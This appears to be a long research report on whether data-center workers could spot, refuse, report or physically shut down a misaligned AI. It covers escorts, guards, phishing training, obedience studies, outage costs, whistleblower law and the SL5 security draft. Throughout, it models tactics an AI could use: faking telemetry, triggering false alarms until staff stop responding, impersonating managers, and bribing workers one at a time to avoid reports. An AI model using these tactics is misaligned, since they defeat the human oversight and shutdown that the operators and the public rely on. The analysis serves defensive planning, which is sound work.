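In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, more than 90% of operators on average trusted their telemetry, but only about 86% were confident that it was complete. This was the first time the survey had asked. In private, many operators say they distrust their data because old systems are unreliable and equipment does not share information. The survey covered owners and operators, who may trust the data more than a night-shift engineer does.

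This trust is normally useful, because a large site has far more sensors than people, and engineers who rechecked every reading would have no time for repairs. The trust would become a problem if a misaligned AI could alter what staff see. If a screen showed that a hall was switched off, an engineer who trusted it would have no reason to walk over and check.

Staff can check many of the building's readings by hand. A handheld thermometer measures the air temperature in an aisle, a clamp meter measures the current in a cable, and many pipes and fuel tanks have mechanical gauges. The electricity company's meter independently measures the whole site's electricity use. A technician can also confirm that a server has power. Error counts, chip temperatures and utilization are harder to verify because they reach the technician through software, so the technician can't confirm that a server's error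 log is genuine.

Technicians would probably soon notice false readings about cooling, because overheated servers slow down or switch off. A false report that servers had stopped could go unnoticed for much longer, especially if the people who ordered the shutdown were in another city and nobody on site had a reason to doubt the screen.

### Escorts who could not judge the work

Checking in person helps only if the person can judge what they find. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department computer systems. The department's rules bar foreigners from accessing its most sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them.

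The engineer would briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would copy and paste the commands with little checking. A contractor, Insight Global, advertised the work starting at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

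US government guidelines for maintenance work in restricted offices require escorts to be technically qualified as well as cleared. Microsoft said that its escorts received specific training and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. A former executive said that audit logs could also reveal problems.

ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had misused the arrangement, so we can't tell from this case how many attacks escorts would miss. But the escorts were much like technicians following somebody else's work order, because both have legitimate access and carry out steps chosen by someone more expert. Technicians do usually know their equipment better than the escorts knew the code.

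The escorts did notice that the arrangement itself was weak, and one of them warned Microsoft repeatedly over several years. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a former contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline. An inspector general's office interviewed him, passed his information to management and closed the case. ProPublica reported that Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the department's cloud systems only after the story came out. It also reported that the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

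### A robot at a locked door

Judging a visitor takes less expertise than judging a script, but people can still get it wrong. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passersby for help. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

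| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot carrying cookies for a fictional delivery company asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

A plausible purpose made individuals four times as likely to let the robot in. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, but nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason for their decision. A uniform and a work order give a visitor to a data center the same kind of plausible purpose.

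The result for groups is more worrying, since an employee with doubts would normally turn to a colleague. Most groups never discussed whether to help, and Booth and colleagues suggest that people kept their doubts to themselves because the others seemed comfortable. One student asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, but the robot repeated its request and the group let it in.

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned, at the door or in an interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb. Participants helped the robot in 13 of those 15 trials and in 29 of the other 57. The difference could be due to chance, but the thought of a bomb did not stop most of these participants from helping.

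These were students reacting to a novelty, and guards on duty might respond differently. Still, Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 test at US airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports are stricter now, and a data center can install doors that admit one person at a time, but such doors would not stop a misaligned AI that worked through someone who already had a badge.

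### Guards who expected a false alarm

Professional guards with expensive equipment failed to stop intruders at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences there and defaced the storage building. The site had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The official account is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the area and missed the activists who had broken in, although they were in the picture. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance because, they said,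 workers often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to the patrol vehicle to surrender.

A senior official told the inquiry that false alarms and heavy use of temporary measures, such as sending an officer to check areas where equipment was broken, may have made the guards complacent. One fixed camera covering the break-in point had been out of service for about six months. Staff tested only whether the equipment was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked. One feature that had failed would probably have revealed the intruders immediately. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. Guards often discovered that a device was broken only when they tried to use it.

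Before the break-in, officials had considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites, partly based on the contractors' self-assessments. One contractor ran the alarms and cameras while another employed the guards. The inquiry also lists an earlier inspection, from 2005, which found that 16 foreign construction workers had entered the site multiple times with false documents.

Most of these conditions could occur at an AI campus, where people work through the night for several employers and staff see many alarms. The activists were not even trying to hide for long. A misaligned AI that controlled an alarm system could also cause false alarms until staff stopped responding to them.

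### Whether coworkers spot an insider

A colleague who has taken a bribe or been threatened may behave differently. *The insider threat* (Bell, Rogers and Pearce, 2019), a study of critical infrastructure, cites earlier research suggesting that warning signs are often visible before an insider acts, but that coworkers usually do not report them. A report for the Department of Energy (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) likewise describes many insider crimes in which managers and coworkers had seen signs of stress or resentment but "no alarms were raised".

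People may also notice an insider's bad behavior but miss the attack. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) describes a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who moved critical software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his coworkers, but he had already planted a program that later deleted the software, at an estimated cost of more than $10 million. Companies often keep such cases quiet, so those in the study may not be typical.

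Warning signs also look more useful in hindsight than they are at the time, because many stressed or resentful workers never harm anyone. Suppose 80 of a site's 800 workers show signs of stress, and one of those 80 is secretly helping an AI. A manager who investigated all 80 would be investigating 79 people who weren't helping it.

The culprit can be hard to find even when the damage is obvious. In 2014, an insider drained the lubricating oil from the turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear plant, which stopped the plant for months. Years later, investigators had still not identified the person.

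All this concerns insiders who know they are doing something wrong. A technician whom an AI has deceived would have nothing to hide and might show no sign of stress. Coworkers could notice the problem only by questioning the task itself, and an AI would try to make the task look ordinary.

### How much training helps

Companies usually respond to deception by training their staff. The best measurements of how well this works come from fake phishing emails, which employers send to see who clicks on a link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, over eight monthly tests. Anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

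Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven tests. Employees who had just taken the hospital system's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

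Few employees paid much attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson had about 19% lower odds of later failing than people who received one and left early, though those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial at a large company, found no benefit from offering employees voluntary training after they clicked on a phishing email, and possibly some harm. Of the employees offered training, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 of those who weren't. One possible reason is that people who click in a test suffer no consequences and feel safer than they should.

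The advice on a training page may affect whether people click on later phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on one email made people somewhat more likely to click on the next. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed this effect, while pages that marked up the clues in the email slightly increased it.

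On average, 12.5% of recipients in that study clicked and 5.6% reported the email. Even a low reporting rate can protect a site if one report is enough. If 24 people on a shift received the same false message and each had a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.944²⁴, or about 75%. If only one person received it, the chance would be 5.6%, so a misaligned AI would have a reason to approach workers one at a time.

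Technicians would usually have more time to become suspicious than these office workers and academics did. But as with the vacation and password emails, a false work order that resembles normal work would probably fool more people than a strange one, whatever their training.

### When staff did notice

Front-line workers do catch intruders and frauds. In June 1972, Frank Wills, a guard at the Watergate complex in Washington, found tape holding a door latch open. He removed it, apparently thinking workers had left it there. When he found new tape on a later round, he called the police, who arrested five burglars in the offices of the Democratic National Committee.

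In 2016, hackers sent false orders to transfer nearly $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. Staff at another bank queried a $20 million payment because the order misspelled "foundation". That payment was stopped, but $81 million had already gone to the Philippines. In 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. When asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, the caller hung up.

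A month after the break-in at Y-12, an inspector riding in a patrol vehicle there spotted a copy of a test that guards were due to take the next day. The inspector reported it, and officials suspended the testing to rewrite it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Many of the guard company's employees had received the test and the answers. Investigators found no evidence that the company had tried to cheat, but they doubted the testimony of contractors who denied any intent to do so, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). A guard company's good test scores may therefore be weak evidence that its guards would notice a real intruder.

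We cannot calculate a success rate from cases like these, but they suggest what gives a fraud away. A capable AI would probably not misspell "foundation", but it might fail the Ferrari executive's question unless it had read the messages that mentioned the book. Wills saw that something had changed because he walked the same route more than once in a night, and that advantage is harder to take away. Guards and technicians who often change jobs or sites are less likely to notice such changes.

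## Would they refuse, report it or cut the power?

Some people report a large bribe offer at once. Detailed accounts exist of two who did, but neither worked in a data center or was dealing with an AI. There is even less evidence on whether workers would cut the power, because nobody has documented a worker shutting down an AI site to stop a model.

### Two people who reported the offer

In July 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, messaged a Tesla employee in Nevada, whom he knew from 2016, and asked to visit. The FBI complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), describes what followed. Kriuchkov took the employee and two companions to Lake Tahoe, paid for their activities and avoided being photographed. On August 3 he drank with the employee until a bar closed, then offered the employee $500,000 to plant malicious software on the company's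 network. His group planned to then steal data and demand a ransom.

The employee told the company's security office, which led the FBI to get involved. Agents watched and recorded when the two men met again four days later. The employee himself asked for $1 million at that meeting, and the group later agreed, though news reports such as Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) often give that sum as the group's offer.

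After the FBI contacted him, Kriuchkov drove overnight to Los Angeles and tried to leave the country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Nevada* (2020). The authorities arrested him there on August 22. He pleaded guilty and received a 10-month sentence, roughly the time he had already served, according to The Independent's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021).

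In the second case, from 2025, a criminal gang messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, and offered him 15% of a ransom for access to his work computer. Tidy recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the gang raised its offer to 25%, with a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000. He consulted a senior editor, then played along to learn how such deals work. After three days he stalled, and the gang flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one. He called the BBC's information security team, which disconnected him from all BBC systems as a precaution.

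Both men knew whom to tell, and their employers took them seriously. Neither had a secret that reporting would expose. The Tesla employee acted out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, according to the complaint, and asked for no reward. Tidy recognized the approach immediately because he covers cybercrime. He temporarily lost his access, and a guard might hesitate to report an offer if it meant losing access to the site.

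The Tesla employee could also identify the man who had flown to Nevada to approach him. An AI would not meet a worker in person, so the worker might have only an anonymous message to report, and police would have nobody to arrest.

These cases are a poor guide to how often people refuse. One became public because prosecutors brought charges, and the other because the target was a journalist. There is no public record when someone deletes a suspicious message or when an insider takes a bribe without getting caught. Kriuchkov claimed that an insider at one earlier target still worked there three and a half years later. Tidy's contact told him, "You'd be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access." Both were trying to recruit someone, so their claims are weak evidence, but the published cases can't rule them out.

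### How many offers before somebody reports one?

A simple model shows why a high refusal rate may not be enough. Suppose an AI approaches workers one at a time. Each accepts with probability *a*, reports the offer with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If a report ends the attempt, the chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is:

*a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)²*a* + … = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

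If 10% would accept and 30% would report, the AI succeeds 25% of the time. If it tried this separately at 20 sites, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Other values give very different results:

| Would accept | Would report | Success at one site | At least one success at 20 independent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 48% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 15% | 96% |
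| 1% | 90% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 6% |

The calculation for 20 sites assumes that they do not warn each other. If the AI approached the sites one at a time and the first report anywhere stopped the whole campaign, its chance of success in the first row would still be 25%, however many sites it tried. But warnings take time. If it approached one person at each of the 20 sites simultaneously, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Someone would almost certainly report the approach, but perhaps too late to prevent a quick act.

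None of these probabilities comes from a measurement of data center staff. The Tesla and BBC cases are public largely because the targets reported them, so they make reporting look more common than it may be. The 5.6% is the average reporting rate for fake phishing emails in the university study by Hydari and colleagues, and people may find an email easier to ignore than a personal offer of $500,000. The Coinbase case suggests that some low-paid workers will accept, but nobody has published how many the criminals asked.

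The model also leaves out two practical factors. An AI could improve its odds by choosing people who seemed likely to accept an offer and unlikely to report it. But someone who accepts may be pretending. Kriuchkov spent two weeks negotiating with a man who was working for the FBI, and an AI that saw only text messages might find such a trap even harder to spot.

### Orders instead of offers

An AI that impersonated a manager would give orders, and people sometimes obey orders to do things they would never do for money. The best-known evidence comes from Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor. In several versions of the experiment, the volunteers heard him complain or scream.

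Milgram varied the arrangement, and obedience changed greatly:

| Arrangement | Volunteers who went on to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| The experimenter gives orders in the room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse first | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Somebody else presses the switch while the volunteer does a related task | 37 of 40 (93%) |
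| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 of 20 |

The telephone result is encouraging because an AI would also give its orders from a distance, and so is the effect of seeing others refuse. But the fourth arrangement is closest to ordinary data center work, in which a technician replaces a part and never sees what the machine does. The last result is also less reassuring for a data center than it looks. When Milgram's experimenters disagreed, volunteers ended the shocks by stopping, but a control-room engineer who did nothing after receiving contradictory orders about a shutdown would leave the machines running.

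Critics dispute what Milgram measured. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied his archive, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis, Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued because they thought they were helping science, not out of blind obedience. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, 70% were ready to continue past the point where the victim first demanded to stop, but nobody continued after the bluntest order, which told them they had no other choice. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a misaligned AI would be more likely to get staff to cooperate by giving them a reason they thought worthy than by ordering them.

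Two studies of hospital nurses are closer to the situation of a worker who gets a strange call on shift. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. A new guard alone at a gate at night is more like the nurses in the first study, and an experienced electrician with colleagues nearby is more like those in the second.

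A few experiments have tested whether people obey robots. At the University of Manitoba, researchers asked fewer than 30 people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, with a person or a small humanoid robot urging them on when they wanted to quit. When a person urged them on, 86% stayed to the end, compared with 46% when the robot did. Several participants argued with the robot or suggested that it was broken. But in a milder Polish version of Milgram's experiment, published in 2023, 90% of participants followed every instruction, whether the instructions came from a robot or a person.

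In a fake fire at Georgia Tech in 2016, all 26 participants followed an emergency guide robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. They could have left the way they had come in. They may have assumed that a robot in a university building was there for a reason. Technicians presumably assume the same about their company's repair software.

People supervised all these experiments, so participants could reasonably believe that a university would not let a robot hurt anyone. The experiments are therefore better evidence that staff would follow instructions from an AI they thought the company had approved than from one they knew was acting against the company.

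### Who can physically stop the machines

Many data halls have an emergency power-off control, often a covered button near an exit, which cuts electricity to the room's equipment, including the supply from backup batteries. It protects people from fire and electrocution. The US electrical code requires a disconnecting control only in computer rooms built under its special wiring rules. Many operators prefer to follow the ordinary rules and omit the button because people sometimes press it by accident.

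Where there is an emergency power-off button, a cleaner could probably press it as easily as an engineer. But it usually cuts power to only one room, and the Abilene campus has eight buildings. Electrical engineers can shut down larger areas by opening breakers, and control-room staff at some sites can do this remotely. The AI company's engineers can usually stop a particular model through software without cutting the power. This is the most precise method, but it may fail if a misaligned AI has tampered with the software.

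A technician at a leased site normally needs a work order to touch a client's servers. The technician may be physically able to switch off a hall, but doing so usually requires approval from managers at both companies. The main exception is immediate physical danger, such as the overheating that led Microsoft to shut down two halls in Sydney. No large operator seems to have published a rule on who may cut the power because a model is out of control, or on whether technicians who suspect this can act alone.

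People who lack clear authority can delay acting even when the danger is obvious. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caught fire after an explosion, and 167 people died. Two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system, which helped feed the fire, even though their managers could see it burning. The public inquiry criticized the managers for not stopping sooner. A data center technician would not have a visible fire as a warning.

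### What a wrong shutdown costs

Shutting down a data center by mistake is expensive. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 operators that had suffered a significant, serious or severe outage in the past three years to estimate its total cost, including lost business and damage to their reputation:

| Total cost | Share of operators |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 29% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 52% |
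| Over $1 million | 19% |

These were mostly conventional sites, and a large AI campus could lose money much faster. If each H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, Abilene would bring in about $1 million an hour, based on Epoch AI's figure of 509,000 H100-equivalents there. Operators may also owe clients penalties under service agreements, which gives managers a reason to discourage staff from acting on a suspicion.

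A worker who cut the power would probably not have to pay these sums but could easily lose their job. Managers also tend to think outages are avoidable. In the same survey, 89% of respondents who had had an outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

In May 2017, British Airways had to cancel hundreds of flights after a power failure at a data center near Heathrow. The airline's parent company said that a contractor had disconnected the power and that its uncontrolled return had damaged equipment. The company estimated the cost at about £80 million, and its chief executive said the contractor had permission to be on the site but not "to do what he did". An AI could use the case as a believable warning to anyone about to cut the power, although the damage came from turning the power back on.

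For society, the risk of a mistaken shutdown can still be worth taking. If a mistaken shutdown would cost *C* and an uncontrolled AI would cause damage *H*, cutting the power reduces expected losses whenever the chance that the AI is out of control exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). With a shutdown cost of $1 million and possible damage of $1 billion, that threshold is about 0.1%. This assumes that cutting the power would prevent the damage. A technician deciding alone would weigh the decision very differently, because they would be blamed for a mistake while the benefit would go to everyone else.

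### Does the law protect someone who speaks up?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the best-known law on AI whistleblowers, but it was not written with data-center workers in mind. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

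Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow", while LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights that causes harm, so on a broad reading anyone who works on information security might qualify. The same argument might cover a guard whom an AI company employs directly to protect its servers, but a technician who only replaces power supplies probably would not qualify.

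A more basic obstacle for most people on site is that these duties bind only "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operator that only rents out a building doesn't qualify, and neither does a guard company. LawAI also notes that the law doesn't cover contractors, although someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee.

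California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If an AI deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days. An employee who had good reason to believe the company had hidden the incident would be protected if they reported it. But an electrician who found a data hall still running after a shutdown order might not be able to name a law that anyone had broken.

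The original version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would have protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. The amended version, signed in March 2026 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, removed the whole section containing these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

New York's general law still applies to workers there. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, it covers self-employed contractors and protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" or refuse to take part in the dangerous practice. Employers may not retaliate by threatening to report a worker to the immigration authorities, which matters for guards and cleaners whose immigration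 status an AI might try to use against them.

The wording has a gap, though. It protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". A misaligned AI would be acting against its company's wishes, so its conduct might not count. A guard's employer is also usually the security firm, not the AI company. On the text of the two laws, the position is roughly this, though no court seems to have ruled on such a case:

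| Worker | California's special AI protection | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's own technician or guard | Only if the job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Covered |
| Technician employed by a separate operator | No, unless the operator also trains frontier models | Covered for reports about the operator |
| Security firm's guard | No | Covered for reports about the security firm |
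| Self-employed electrician | Probably not | Covered for reports about the company that hired them |

These laws protect people who report a danger, and New York's also protects refusal, but neither clearly protects someone who cuts the power. They also do not cover every site. LawAI notes that California's law applies only to people whose employment contract is under California law, so it would not normally help a technician in Abilene, Texas. Texas has a whistleblower statute for public employees, but private employers there can generally dismiss staff at will, with a narrow exception that protects workers fired solely for refusing to commit a crime.

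Other lawmakers have proposed or passed broader protections. Six U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would cover independent contractors nationwide. Illinois has passed a law that requires developers to notify every employee of their rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

Even where a worker qualifies for protection from retaliation, the penalties are small for a large company. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, though the worker can also sue. A lawsuit takes months or years, and a guard may need money for rent long before it ends.

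### Refusing together

Managers can replace one technician who refuses an order for a night much more easily than a whole shift. Organized refusal seems to be rare in this industry, and no strike by technicians or guards is known to have shut down a large AI data center. In a 2021 dispute, Shannon Wait, a technician employed by a staffing company at a Google data center in South Carolina, was suspended after she complained on Facebook about working conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union took up her case, and a settlement required the companies to tell workers that they could discuss pay and conditions. Her complaints were about matters as ordinary as a broken water bottle, so a contractor might well expect trouble for reporting something more serious.

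US labor law makes it harder for everyone on a site to act together. The federal labor board can't certify a union to represent guards if that union also admits other kinds of workers, so guards and technicians usually need separate unions. The law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but a protest about what a model is doing might not be protected.

A sudden walkout also carries legal risks. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the US Supreme Court let a company sue a union whose drivers had gone on strike with wet concrete in their trucks, because the drivers had not taken reasonable care to protect the company's property from imminent damage. Data center workers who went home without cutting the power would probably be safer legally than those who cut it, but they would leave the machines running.

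## Which insider-risk controls cover these workers today?

Official security guidance covers guards, cleaners and visiting engineers as well as direct employees, but most of it is voluntary for private data centers. Newer rules for AI sites focus on preventing the theft of model weights. The strictest, a draft from March 2026, would require an escort for almost every outside worker who enters a server hall, but no operator seems to have adopted it.

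### From hiring to leaving

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. Federal agencies and some of their contractors must follow it, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) quotes many of the catalog's rules on staff in full. The British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has written guidance specifically for data centers.

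The controls apply in sequence, starting with the job rather than the person. If a contractor sends an electrician to a site for six months, the operator should rate the risk of the job before anyone considers the electrician. NIST asks organizations to rate every position's risk by the damage somebody in it could do, and to set the depth of screening to match. An electrician who can open the main breakers would presumably rate higher than one who repairs office lighting, but NIST leaves that judgment to the organization.

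The operator or contractor then screens the electrician. NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023) recommends checks that include identity and the right to work for permanent, temporary and contract staff. It also recommends screening people who move to a new job within the company, because it may carry more risk.

Once approved, the electrician signs an access agreement and gets a badge that should open only the doors needed for the job. Anyone without the required approval goes in with an escort who has it. For maintenance work, NIST also requires that whoever supervises an unapproved worker be technically competent to do so. The "digital escorts" on Microsoft's Defense Department work often lacked that competence.

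Monitoring continues for as long as the electrician works there. NIST describes an insider-threat program that combines computer records with other information, such as personnel files, and involves lawyers because of the privacy risks. NPSA suggests repeat vetting, attentive line managers and using IT logs to spot unusual behavior. Logs probably contain more information about an engineer who works at a screen all day than about a guard or cleaner, whose main record may be a list of doors opened.

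NPSA also recommends a confidential way for anyone to report concerns about anyone else with access, including managers and visitors. When a worker leaves, NIST requires the organization to disable their accounts, take back badges and keys, and hold an exit interview. Outside firms must tell the organization when one of their badge holders leaves or changes jobs. If a guard company forgets, a former guard's badge may keep working.

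NPSA recommends applying the same measures to contractors as to direct employees. Where that is impossible, it advises the operator to assess the risk and find alternative measures. It says standards slip because contractors often start at short notice, which creates pressure to skip screening, and because some stay for years on renewed contracts with little or no further screening. It adds that contractors' income can be irregular, which gives some of them a motive to take money.

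One gap is that NPSA counts people as insiders only if they exploit, or intend to exploit, their access for unauthorized purposes, so a technician who followed an AI's false work order in good faith would not qualify. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), uses a wider definition that includes AI agents, as well as employees and contractors who expose models or data unintentionally.

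### The Security Level 5 draft

The strictest proposal grew out of RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels for AI developers, each corresponding to a stronger attacker. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

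Companies seem far from that. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, because the companies do not publish their levels.

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies and data center operators. Version 0.1 of its draft standard adds requirements to SP 800-53. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training program, her team is also building mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies.

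The draft would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to protected models and to infrastructure that is critical for security:

| Level | Vetting | Main obligations | Entry to protected zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A detailed background form | Confidentiality and acceptance of monitoring | Escorted |
| 3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs | Escorted |
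| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel, and accepting that some acts need two people's approval | Escorted |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Also special rules for custodians of model weights, and restrictions after leaving | Unescorted, with two authorized people present |

The employer would rescreen people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It would also rescreen anyone who moved to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raised a concern.

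The protected areas, called Red Zones, contain all the hardware on the SL5 network, so they would include server halls. Everyone would enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, designed to stop one person from following another in. Vendors would have a level 5 escort the whole time, and somebody would log everything they did. Even level 4 employees would need an escort.

Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Taken literally, the escort rule would also require guards who respond inside a Red Zone to have level 5 clearance or an escort who could get there equally fast.

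The power and cooling plant may be outside these zones. The draft defines a Red Zone by its connection to protected information, so a generator yard without one could have ordinary controls. The engineers there, whose absence would be most likely to shut down a data hall, would still get a sensitivity level, but the two-person rule might not apply to them. A technician who repairs the liquid-cooling equipment between the racks, however, would be inside a Red Zone.

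The SL5 network also has no connection to the internet, because the draft covers only developing models and using them inside the company. Data halls that serve a public chatbot would need a different standard.

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting the strongest feasible private imitation of a government clearance, but they do not know whether it is enough. They think companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, because private employers can use only sources they may lawfully consult. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise proposes a national program that would cover personnel as well as hardware and software. Thiergart and colleagues have also not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

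They describe a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat and say defenses against it overlap substantially with defenses against states. This version has no measures specific to misaligned AI, but later versions probably will.

### Escorts at a site with a hundred staff

No published estimate seems to exist of how many escorts such a site would need. The estimate below is for a site with 100 staff, about 24 of whom are there at any time, and depends on these assumptions:

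- All the server halls are Red Zones, and the site runs three eight-hour shifts every day of the week.
- Vendors have five crews in the halls at once during the day, one in the evening and one at night. Each visit lasts four hours.
- The site's own technicians work on four separate jobs at once during the day, and on two in the evening and at night.
- An escort can watch only one job at a time.
- A full-time employee works 40 hours a week, so covering one eight-hour post all week takes 56 ÷ 40 = 1.4 people, before holidays and sickness.

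The two-person rule can be read in two ways. It may be enough for two cleared people to be somewhere in the zone, or there may have to be two at every job. The result also depends on whether the site's own technicians have level 5 clearance:

| Site's own technicians | Cleared people at each job | Extra by day | Extra in the evening | Extra at night | Full-time employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
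| Cleared | One | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cleared | Two | 14 | 4 | 4 | 31 |
| Not cleared | One | 9 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Not cleared | Two | 18 | 6 | 6 | 42 |

In the second row, for example, the day shift needs ten escorts for the five vendor crews and a cleared partner for each of the four technicians, or 14 extra posts. All three shifts together need 22, which takes about 31 people (22 × 1.4). A site with 100 staff would therefore have to hire or reassign between 10 and 42 people.

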